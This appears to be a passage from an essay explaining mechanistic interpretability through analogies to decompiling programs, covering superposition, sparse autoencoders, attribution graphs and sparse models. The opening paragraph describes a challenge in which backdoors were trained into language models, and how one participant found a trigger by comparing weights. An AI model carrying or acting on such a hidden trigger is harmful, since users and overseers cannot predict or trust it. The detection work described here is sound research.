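Alex made the most progress by asking what a puzzle-maker would have built. People could ask the same question about trained language models in a later Jane Street challenge, for which the company had trained a backdoor into each of three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one participant spent about a month on prompts and activations without success. On the last day, the participant subtracted the public model's weights from the altered ones and looked at which tokens the differences responded to most strongly. In one model, several of these tokens contained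 the letter O and full stops. Gemini helped to interpret them, and the participant found that typing in a bare grid made the model simulate Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many neighbours they have.

The participant didn't solve the other two models, despite knowing that someone had hidden something in each and having the original weights for comparison. Researchers who study an ordinary language model may have neither advantage. They can ask its developers what they wanted it to do, but even Jane Street, which designed its MD5 network by hand, was wrong about what the network computed.

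## Finding the variables

Alex could match neurons in the MD5 network to a program's variables because the network's designers had stored each bit exactly. In a trained network, nobody chooses how variables are stored. Researchers see a vector of activations, often thousands of numbers long, and Olah argued that they have to work out which combinations of those numbers act as variables before they can interpret the weights.

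### When a neuron is a variable

There is no reason to expect each dimension of the residual stream to hold one feature, convenient as that would be. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues point out that one could apply an invertible linear transformation to a word embedding, and its inverse to the weights that read it, without changing what the network computes, so no axis of the space is special.

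An activation function makes the neuron axes special because it acts on each neuron separately. Suppose a ReLU layer has one neuron for feature A and one for feature B, so that A alone gives (1, 0) and B alone gives (0, 1). Rotating both by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) for A and (−0.71, 0.71) for B. Without the ReLU, a later layer could rotate them back. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so A and B together give (0, 1.41), but so does B alone at twice the strength, and no later layer can distinguish the two cases. Training therefore somewhat favors lining features up with neurons.

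Often this incentive is not enough, and neurons end up polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, list three possible reasons. The features may be at right angles to each other but rotated away from the neurons. Noise added during training may cause the network to store each feature redundantly across several neurons. Or the layer may be in superposition, with more features than neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, add that random starting weights can put several features on one neuron, and training can leave them there even if other neurons are free. They note that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model. The cause matters because a rotation, unlike superposition, can be undone exactly.

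Larger units don't solve the problem. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads are polysemantic too, and that whole layers are too coarse.

### Five features in two dimensions

To study superposition, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list of features x into fewer numbers h and then restore it:

```
h  = W x
x' = ReLU(W^T h + b)
```

With five features and two numbers, W is a grid with two rows and five columns, and each column is the direction that represents one feature. `W^T` is the same grid with its rows and columns swapped. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Some features count for more in the loss.

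When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, and the others are 144° apart. To read a feature, the network multiplies h by that feature's direction, so for directions of length 1 the interference between two features is the cosine of the angle between them. This is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. If feature 1 has the value 1 and the others are 0, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the negative ones. A bias of −0.31 removes the small positive ones but also lowers the correct reading to 0.69.

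Some interference is unavoidable. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, Shi and colleagues give d(d − m)/m as a lower bound on the squared interference summed over all ordered pairs. The bound is 7.5 for five directions in two dimensions, and the pentagon meets it exactly.

It becomes a serious problem when several features are active at once. The readings below use directions of length 1 and a bias of −0.31, but a trained network learns its own values.

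| Features with the value 1 | Readings of features 1 to 5 | After bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, the network misses both features that are present and reports one that is absent. But this can only happen when at least two features are active. If each is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least two are active on 8% of inputs. A network that dropped three features would lose something on 27% of inputs. If each is active 1% of the time, the figures are 0.1% and 3%, so the relative advantage over dropping features grows as features become rarer.

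Larger layers have room for more features because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the lower bound on the worst interference between any two is only 0.03.

### How this differs from packed memory

Programmers also put several variables in one place. A day of the week fits in 3 bits and an hour in 5, so both fit in one byte:

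```
packed = day * 32 + hour
hour   = packed % 32
day    = packed / 32      (ignoring the remainder)
```

Someone who mistook this byte for a single variable would see a number that made little sense, much like a polysemantic neuron. Once they worked out the layout, they could read either field exactly, whatever the other contained. This isn't possible for the pentagon, because the reading for feature 1 depends on which other features are active. A packed byte also holds at most 8 bits, while a layer in superposition can take on more features but gets noisier as it does.

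C's `union` is perhaps a closer match. It gives two variables the same memory, and the programmer has to guarantee that the program uses only one at a time. A network has no such guarantee and merely benefits from its features rarely occurring together.

Whether a variable can be found also depends on how one reads the memory. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features, each 0 or 1, are stored in a single number, h = f1 − f2. ReLU(h) gives f1 and ReLU(−h) gives f2, unless both are active. But no linear formula can explain more than half the variance of either feature, however rarely both are active. Researchers often look for a variable with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations trained to predict some property, but the probe can score poorly even when the network stores the variable.

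### Sparse autoencoders

In the toy networks, the feature directions are simply the columns of W. In a language model they are unknown, and the usual way to look for them is to train a sparse autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained many of these on a layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They recorded the layer's activations, 2,304 numbers per token, on 500 million tokens of text. Each autoencoder had 73,728 units, called latents, and the standard form works like this:

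```
encode:    z  = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
decode:    x' = W_dec z + b_dec
minimize:  |x - x'|^2 + lambda * (z1 + z2 + z3 + ...)
```

The encoder turns the activations x into a long list z of latent values, most of them zero. The decoder has one direction for each latent. It multiplies each direction by its latent's value and adds the results to reconstruct x. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty weighted by lambda.

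The pentagon shows how the penalty favors a latent that matches a feature. Feature 2 points in the direction (0.31, 0.95). Two latents that point along the axes can rebuild it perfectly with a penalty of 0.31 + 0.95 = 1.26, but one latent that points along the feature can do so with a penalty of 1. (This assumes decoder directions of length 1; otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the penalty by using small latent values and long directions.) Some newer designs replace the penalty with a rule, such as TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents and sets the others to zero.

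The last step is to name the variables. A person or a language model reads the texts on which a latent is most active and proposes a description, such as "legal terms". A good description should also predict where the latent will be active in other texts. Such labels can seem more meaningful than they are. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which the texts that most activated random directions showed coherent patterns about as often as those that most activated trained neurons.

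### How the recovered variables fail

Sparse autoencoders leave part of the activations unexplained. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' comparisons, fully trained autoencoders explained about 85% of the variance. The unexplained part can matter a great deal for how well the model predicts text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that when other researchers replaced one layer of GPT-4 with a 16-million-latent autoencoder, the model predicted text only as well as it had after 10% of its training compute.

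The latents may also divide the activations in the wrong places. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of an autoencoder with separate latents for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. This problem, called feature splitting, gets worse with more latents. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes a latent for words starting with S that doesn't activate on "short".

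The penalty itself encourages this. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" by two perpendicular directions of length 1. If an autoencoder has a latent for each direction, the penalty on the word "short" is 1 + 1 = 2. If the latent for "short" instead points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the same activations alone, and the penalty falls to √2, or about 1.41. The "starts with S" latent is then inactive on that word, like a variable `starts_with_s` in code that is true for "snake" and false for "short". The rebuilding error is zero either way, so it can't be used to detect the problem.

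The researcher also chooses the number of latents, whereas a reverse engineer would distrust a tool that found more variables in a binary whenever he asked for more. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that as the number of latents grows, many of the additional ones are narrower versions of existing latents rather than new concepts.

Since nobody knows the true features of a language model, the clearest tests use artificial activations. Korznikov and colleagues built theirs from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each of four types of autoencoder 3,200 latents, one for each direction. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. The other three types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were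 much rarer, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

Other tests on artificial data also show that sparse autoencoders can reconstruct their inputs well without learning the true features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs with near-perfect reconstruction, none of which recovered the full set of known features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found the same gap between reconstruction and latent quality on larger, more realistic data with correlated and hierarchical features. One design it tested improved its reconstruction by exploiting noise from superposition, without learning the features.

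On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with baselines whose encoder or decoder directions stayed at, or close to, random values. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted edits to the model's behaviour, while the trained versions scored 0.90 and 0.72. One of the baselines could still learn quite a lot, because it let each direction move up to 37° from its starting point, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature it was originally perpendicular to. Even so, a score that barely separates trained autoencoders from the baselines can't show that a latent is one of the model's own variables. These results are consistent with the disappointment of Nanda's team at Google DeepMind.

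### Splitting the weights instead

Sparse autoencoders describe what is in memory but not the instructions that use it. Parameter decomposition instead splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. Each piece therefore supplies a candidate variable and an instruction that uses it.

The input weights of the six-weight network for abs(x − y) can be split like this:

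```
 1 -1       1 -1       0  0
-1  1   =   0  0   +  -1  1
```

One piece sends x − y to neuron a, and the other sends y − x to neuron b. If x is larger, b is zero with or without the second piece, so deleting that piece wouldn't change the output for this input.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists four requirements for a decomposition. The pieces must add up to the original weights. As few as possible should be active on any given input. Deleting any combination of the inactive pieces must not change the output. Each piece should be as simple as possible.

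"In any combination" is a strict condition. If two pieces cancel each other out, deleting both would change nothing, but deleting only one would change the output, so both have to count as active. The condition is meant to prevent feature splitting. If a method broke one real mechanism into many narrow variants and marked only one as active, turning some of the others back on would distort the output.

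Simplicity is harder to define. The whole grid above could also be a single piece that reads x − y and writes it to a and its negative to b. In their decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of pieces like this that did one job when their input was positive and an unrelated job when it was negative. They now penalise pieces that are often active, which favours splitting them.

According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the methods differ mainly in how they decide which pieces are active. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025) keeps the pieces that contribute most to the output, as measured by an attribution score. Each piece is as large as the whole network, so the method takes a lot of computation. Stochastic parameter decomposition uses the small pieces described here and trains a second network to predict, for each input, how important each piece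 is on a scale from 0 to 1. It then weakens the less important pieces at random and checks the output. Bushnaq and colleagues' version also searches for the combination of deletions that harms the output most.

On toy networks, these methods have recovered known mechanisms that were spread over several neurons, heads or layers, worked on features in superposition, or needed more than one dimension. They also found induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, in a transformer trained on a toy version of that task.

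By July 2026, the largest model these methods had decomposed in every layer was a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embedding. Earlier work had decomposed only one layer of a larger model, GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed up to 38,912 pieces when they decomposed the four-layer model. Training left about 10,000 in use, with an average of 205 active per token. One piece responds to the word "it", another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". When they varied the number allowed from half to four times the original, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, the number of latents in transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate an MLP layer's computation, grew roughly in step with the number allowed.

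That is good evidence against splitting, but the decomposition is still far from exact. With all its pieces on, the model did as well as the original had after 82% of its training compute, but with only the pieces marked as active on each input, it did only as well as the original had after 12%. The deletions also fail the strict condition when a search for a bad combination runs long enough. After 20 steps, the model's predictions had moved moderately away from the original's (a divergence of 0.83), and after 160 steps they bore little relation to them (a divergence of 25). Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be undesirable, but don't claim to know how much is enough. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* reduces the computation needed by decomposing only the mechanisms that handle a chosen set of inputs.

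### Computing with shared neurons

The layer discussed so far only stores features. Networks also have to compute new ones, and Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value networks computed more features than they had neurons. Mathematicians have since asked how many features a network can compute with a given number of neurons.

Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that computes "A and B" for every pair of features at once. Each neuron receives a random selection of the features, all with a weight of 1, and has a bias of −1, so it activates only if at least two of them are present. Averaging the neurons that receive both A and B gives the reading for "A and B". If only A and B are present, all of these neurons output 1, so the reading is 1. If only A and C are present, and each neuron receives a tenth of the features, a tenth of these neurons also receive C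 and output 1 by mistake, so the reading is 0.1 instead of 0. More active features cause more of these mistakes, so the construction again depends on sparsity.

It is also useful only in very large networks. When each feature has its own input neuron, the required width grows only as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. For a million features, that is about 25 billion neurons, ignoring any constant factor.

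Adler and Shavit (2024) proved a limit on how many such pairs a network can compute when the list of pairs can be chosen arbitrarily. Specifying which pair each of n outputs depends on takes roughly n log n bits, which the weights must store. A layer with m neurons has about m² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the network has a fixed depth, n can be at most about m²/log m. For 1,000 neurons, that is roughly 100,000 operations, ignoring constant factors. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit. The limit doesn't apply to a single fixed task, such as computing all pairs at once, because the weights then don't need to record which pairs were chosen. It is much lower than the number of features a layer can store, which can grow exponentially with m.

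A layer could carry out far more operations than it has neurons, with each result spread over many neurons and each neuron contributing to many results. A search for one variable per location would then be unlikely to succeed, and the number of weights would be a better guide to how much there is to find.

Whether training produces such layers is less clear. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. But Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the network's layout had accidentally mixed the features in the target, and that the advantage vanished without this mixing. In a follow-up, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network on the task without the mixing. With the usual squared error,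 the network handled half the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it handled all 100. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's pattern of activations onto another feature's neurons, the output switched to the other feature in every pair they tried. So this network did have shared variables that could be found, but only as groups of neurons.

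Finding a computed value doesn't show that the network uses it. Hänni and colleagues proved that suitable random layers make "A and B" readable for every pair of features A and B, with an error that shrinks as the layer gets wider. A probe could therefore find a variable that no later layer uses.

### Variables that are not single numbers

All of these methods look for quantities that can be represented by one number along one direction. The circles in the modular-addition networks need two. If the numbers 0 to 11 are spaced evenly around a circle starting at 0°, 2 sits at 60° and 10 at 300°, and both have a horizontal coordinate of 0.5. Similarly, 2 and 4 have the same vertical coordinate. Identifying a number takes both coordinates, which belong together like the fields of a C `struct`.

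Bereska and Gavves discuss a test for such cases by Engels and colleagues, in which a feature counts as reducible if it splits into statistically independent parts or is a mixture of parts that never occur together. The coordinates of a circle do not split this way because each restricts the other. A sparse autoencoder could still describe the circle with twelve latents, one for each hour, or with more latents for shorter arcs. The result would be a set of unrelated yes-or-no variables that omits the fact that 3 comes between 2 and 4, which the addition depends on.

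Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models also represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions, though nobody knows how common this is.

In a recurrent network, a variable's position in the hidden state can change over time. Shi and colleagues describe work by Sharma and colleagues (2026) on networks that had to repeat their input after a delay. At every step, the recurrent weights turned the stored features to a new direction, so a value's position depended on how long ago it had arrived. When the hidden state had two numbers and there was no delay, the networks they analysed kept five features, arranged in a pentagon. They kept three features with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two steps, and one with any longer delay.

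## Finding functions and control flow

After working out the variables, a decompiler uses the jumps in a compiled program to rebuild its functions, conditions and loops. A transformer has no jumps and runs every layer on every token in the same order.

### Loops, lookups and branches

Since the number of layers is fixed, one pass through a transformer can't repeat a step until some condition is met. The program that generates text supplies a loop by running the network again for each new token:

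```
while the last token is not an end marker:
    scores = network(text)
    text   = text + pick(scores)
```

Each pass through this loop runs the entire network. A result from the last layer can reach the first layer only as a token of text, so writing out intermediate steps gives a model more layers to work with.

Attention moves data between token positions within a forward pass. A head computes which tokens to copy from, so the same weights can fetch different data on different inputs, much as a program can compute an address and read the data stored there.

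Each ReLU neuron acts as a small `if`, so the network's branches are in its neurons. Unlike an `if` in C, a ReLU can't choose between two unrelated results, because its two branches meet at zero. A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2<sup>n</sup> activation patterns, or combinations of neurons that are on and off. In a plain stack of layers, each pattern reduces the network to a linear formula, so one could try to decompile the network by listing every pattern with its formula.

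This works for the six-weight network that computes the gap between x and y. It has four patterns, one of which never occurs, and the other three give x − y, y − x and 0. But suppose a network adds up the gaps for 20 pairs of numbers, using two neurons for each pair. Its 40 neurons have about a trillion patterns, and about a million of them occur even if no pair is ever equal. Every formula on the list would be correct, but a reader could easily miss that the network does the same thing to each pair:

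```
return sum(abs(x[i] - y[i]) for i in range(20))
```

Researchers have to find units larger than single branches to get a short account like this. A function would be a group of weights that does one job on many inputs, and a call would be whatever makes the network apply that group to a particular input.

### Vectors that select a function

Given the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, up:", a language model usually continues with "down". To do this, it has to infer from the examples that the task is to give opposites. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) investigates where in the model that information is stored.

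They started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 attention heads. For each task, they averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts. Then they hid the task by shuffling the answers in the prompts, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts. A task's function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the ten heads that did the most to restore the right answer.

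To test a vector, they added it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network. The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks, including opposites, plurals and translation into French.

| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
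| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These effects are large, although the test included only words that the model got right when it had ten proper examples. Adding an average of the whole residual stream to GPT-J gave only 9.5% with no examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the opposite of x 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it.

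The vector had much less effect when Todd and colleagues added it in late layers, which suggests that it triggers a computation in the layers that follow rather than producing the answer directly. They compare it to a function reference, a value that a program can pass to specify which function to run. So they found what selects the function, but not how the later layers compute it.

Later work found limits to how far this generalizes. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that vectors tend to work only when taken from the colon just before an answer, and that they failed to make Gemma 3 models perform a task without examples. The heads may now be easier to find. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks the heads in GPT-2 by how far their outputs on a task differ from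 their usual average, which avoids overwriting them one by one.

A function also takes arguments. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku prompts that asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found separate groups of features for the operation, the word and the language, and could change each one independently. Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt produced a synonym in all three languages. Replacing "small" with "hot" produced the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. This looks a lot like `opposite("small", language="French")`, although the synonym features had to be about four times as active as usual before the model produced a synonym.

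### Looking up a variable

Programs also have to keep track of which value belongs to which name. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied this with short stories, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model must say what Carla believes the cup contains.

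They propose that the model numbers the characters, objects and drinks in order of appearance. At the word "coffee", it stores the numbers for Carla and the cup together with the drink's own number. The question brings up the numbers for Carla and the cup again, and attention uses them in two steps:

```
drink  = find_drink(character=2, object=2)   # the second drink
answer = read_word(drink)                    # "coffee"
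```

Prakash and colleagues call each step a lookback and compare it to dereferencing a pointer, or using a stored address to fetch the data there. To test this, they made a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They then ran the model on the first story, replacing the last token's activations with those from the second story, one layer at a time.

| Layer replaced | Answer | What the activations seem to hold |
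|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | Beer | "The first drink" |
| After 56 | Tea | The word itself |

After layer 56, the answer changed to tea in all 80 stories tested. The more interesting result is beer, which isn't the right answer to either story. Beer is the first drink in the original story, so this result makes sense if the replaced activations contained a pointer to the first drink. Copying the answer itself would have given tea.

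In another experiment, Prakash and colleagues added a sentence saying that one character could see the other's actions. They then swapped in activations from a matching story. Swapping those for the added sentence changed the answer up to about layer 23, and swapping those for the question and answer tokens changed it from about layer 31. Between those layers, they had to swap both to change the answer, as one would expect if a pointer in one place has to match an address in the other.

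This is closer to searching a table by key than to following a pointer in C, which holds an exact address, because an attention head scores every earlier token and favours the best match. The 80 stories are also very simple, with only two characters and two objects, and include only ones that the model answered correctly. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examines how lookup by position fails when a text contains more groups of things. It proposes that models also find an item through the word it goes with, or through a pointer from the item back to itself.

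The idea that models tag related words is older. Prakash and colleagues credit Feng and Steinhardt (2023) with finding "binding IDs" that link things mentioned together, and Dai and colleagues (2024) with finding the order numbers. They also describe how Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on symbolic programs and saw it progress from shallow shortcuts to binding variables systematically.

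### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Prakash and colleagues started with a guess about the mechanism and then tested it. Attribution graphs are meant to show the steps behind an output without such a guess. Anthropic introduced them in March 2025 and also used them in the experiments on opposites. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and applies it to the prompt `calc: 36+59=`.

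They first train a replacement for the model's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of features that each read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training makes these outputs match the original's while keeping few features active. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and an average reconstruction error of 21.7%. On a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. (The researchers had left out the easy ones.)

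That is not accurate enough, so they adjust the replacement for each prompt. They add whatever error remains at each layer as a fixed correction, and also fix the attention patterns to the ones the original model computed. The replacement now gives exactly the original's output on this prompt. Fixing these values also makes the connections between features linear, so each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features:

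```
contribution = activation of the earlier feature * weight between them
```

The graph has a node for each active feature and an arrow for each contribution. It can have millions of arrows, so a program removes those that matter least to the output, and people then group similar features by hand.

For 36 + 59, the graph shows two main routes to the answer. One estimates the size of the sum, while the other works out its last digit:

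```
rough  = about 36 + about 60            # near 92
last   = table[6][9]                    # ends in 5
answer = the number near rough that ends in last
```

The result is 95. The model reaches it without the carrying step people use on paper, because the estimate already provides the tens digit. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the usual method of carrying the 1.

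The table is necessary because a feature adds up its inputs and is active only if the total, including a constant, is above zero. Suppose one feature could detect every sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. It would be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both totals would be positive. But the same inputs can also be paired as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, and the totals for these pairs would add up to the same amount as the first two. At least one would have to be positive, so the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore needs intermediate features for particular pairs, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9".

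To check the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of one group of features at a time in the original model. Reversing "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit route but left the estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers, because 98 would fit 9 + 9 = 18, but reversing "ends in 9" gave 91 instead of the 92 expected from 6 + 6.

These checks are not fully independent of the graph. Lindsey and colleagues kept the attention patterns fixed during the interventions, and they acknowledge that some effects on other features are bound to agree with the graph because of how they intervene. They put the most weight on changes in the model's output. In a broader test of pairs of features, the graph's predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, but predictions about layers further downstream were much worse.

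The best evidence that part of this circuit is a function is that the model also uses it in other texts. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in a list of academic references, just before the publication year of volume 36 of a journal. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. So the model uses the same small table even when no sum is written out, much as a program can call one function from several places.

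Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An attribution graph is more like a trace, a record of what a program did on one run, than like source code. The trace is also incomplete, because fixing the attention patterns leaves out the computation that determines where data goes. For example, when "Aunt" appears again after "Aunt Sally", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". According to Ameisen and colleagues, the graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model found the name by looking for what had followed "Aunt" before. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues,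 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

Attribution graphs also omit inactive features, whereas a program's source code includes the branches that didn't run. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has features for being unable to answer, and features for well-known people switch them off. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan leaves out these inactive features, even though their being off is part of why the model answers.

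Two possible ways to look beyond a single prompt are to combine many graphs and to read the transcoder's weights directly, since the weights are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found that the weights are hard to interpret because some large ones connect features that are never active together and so never affect each other. The weights made much more sense when the researchers included only features active on addition problems.

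A network also lacks clear boundaries between functions. A compiled function usually has an address where it starts and an instruction that returns to the caller, but the researchers grouped the features in an attribution graph in whatever way they found useful. When they collected 12 prompts that the model continues with "during", they found no feature that was active on all of them. The transcoder contained many narrower features rather than the single function that a programmer would expect to output "during". *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to form the groups automatically, but *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to models that also process images, still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

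One operation may also exist in several places. A program can call the same function at any point, but a transformer can use the weights of its tenth layer only at the tenth layer. If a later step in the same pass needs the same operation, the network needs another copy. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a graph made with ordinary transcoders, which handle one layer each, contained a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder merges these repeated features, which makes the graph easier to read but hides how Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other in turn, which the layer-by-layer graph showed.

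Self-repair, in which other parts compensate for one that researchers remove, causes a different problem. A small example shows how misleading it can be:

```
main   = 3
backup = ReLU(3 - main)
output = main + backup
```

The output is 3. Setting `main` to 0 raises `backup` to 3, so the output doesn't change. Setting `backup` to 0 has no effect, because it was already 0. Someone who removed one part at a time would conclude that neither matters, but removing both reduces the output to 0. A programmer could find the backup by reading the second line of the source code. In a trained network, a researcher might have to test parts in pairs, and GPT-J's 448 attention heads make about 100,000 pairs.

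Parts that work in parallel can cause similar confusion even without compensation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues found a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a shortcut. Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to Sacramento, so the model does use the intermediate step. But because of the shortcut, the two-step program doesn't fully explain why the model answers Austin.

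### Training networks that are easier to decompile

Another approach is to train a network so that its parts are easier to separate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

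The researchers tested the sparse models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when they fixed the rest of the model at its average values. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models (ordinary ones, with few zero weights) that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit from the full model badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

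The circuit for quotation marks has 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The circuit's parts have only 41 connections in total, so Gao and colleagues think someone could have found this circuit without knowing the task.

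A circuit for closing lists shows that such an account can predict mistakes. In Python, a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The model detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far, then treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two in 20 tokens also give 0.1, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a simple one. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

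The models also learned to look up variables. Given `current = set()`, one head copies the name `current` to the `set()` token. When the name appears again, another head uses it to find that token and retrieve the type. This resembles the lookbacks in Llama, but here the researchers traced it to seven attention channels (single dimensions within the heads). They describe this circuit as only partly interpretable. They examined only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

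Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce models as capable as the best dense ones. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists the same limit.

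Sparse models might still help explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and a dense model's. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

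The weights in a readable circuit for one task may also be used for other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, deleted individual non-zero weights and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short Python function to describe those places. To pass, a description had to account for at least 75% of the weight's effect, on average over ten new samples of text. About 15% of the non-zero weights had a description that passed in one of Gao and colleagues' models and 10% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. The descriptions specify when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

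## Extracting automata and rules

Computer scientists began trying to turn trained networks into programs around 1990. They looked for finite automata in small recurrent networks. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and reads a string one symbol at a time. The current state and the symbol determine the next state, and the automaton accepts the string if it finishes in a state marked as accepting.

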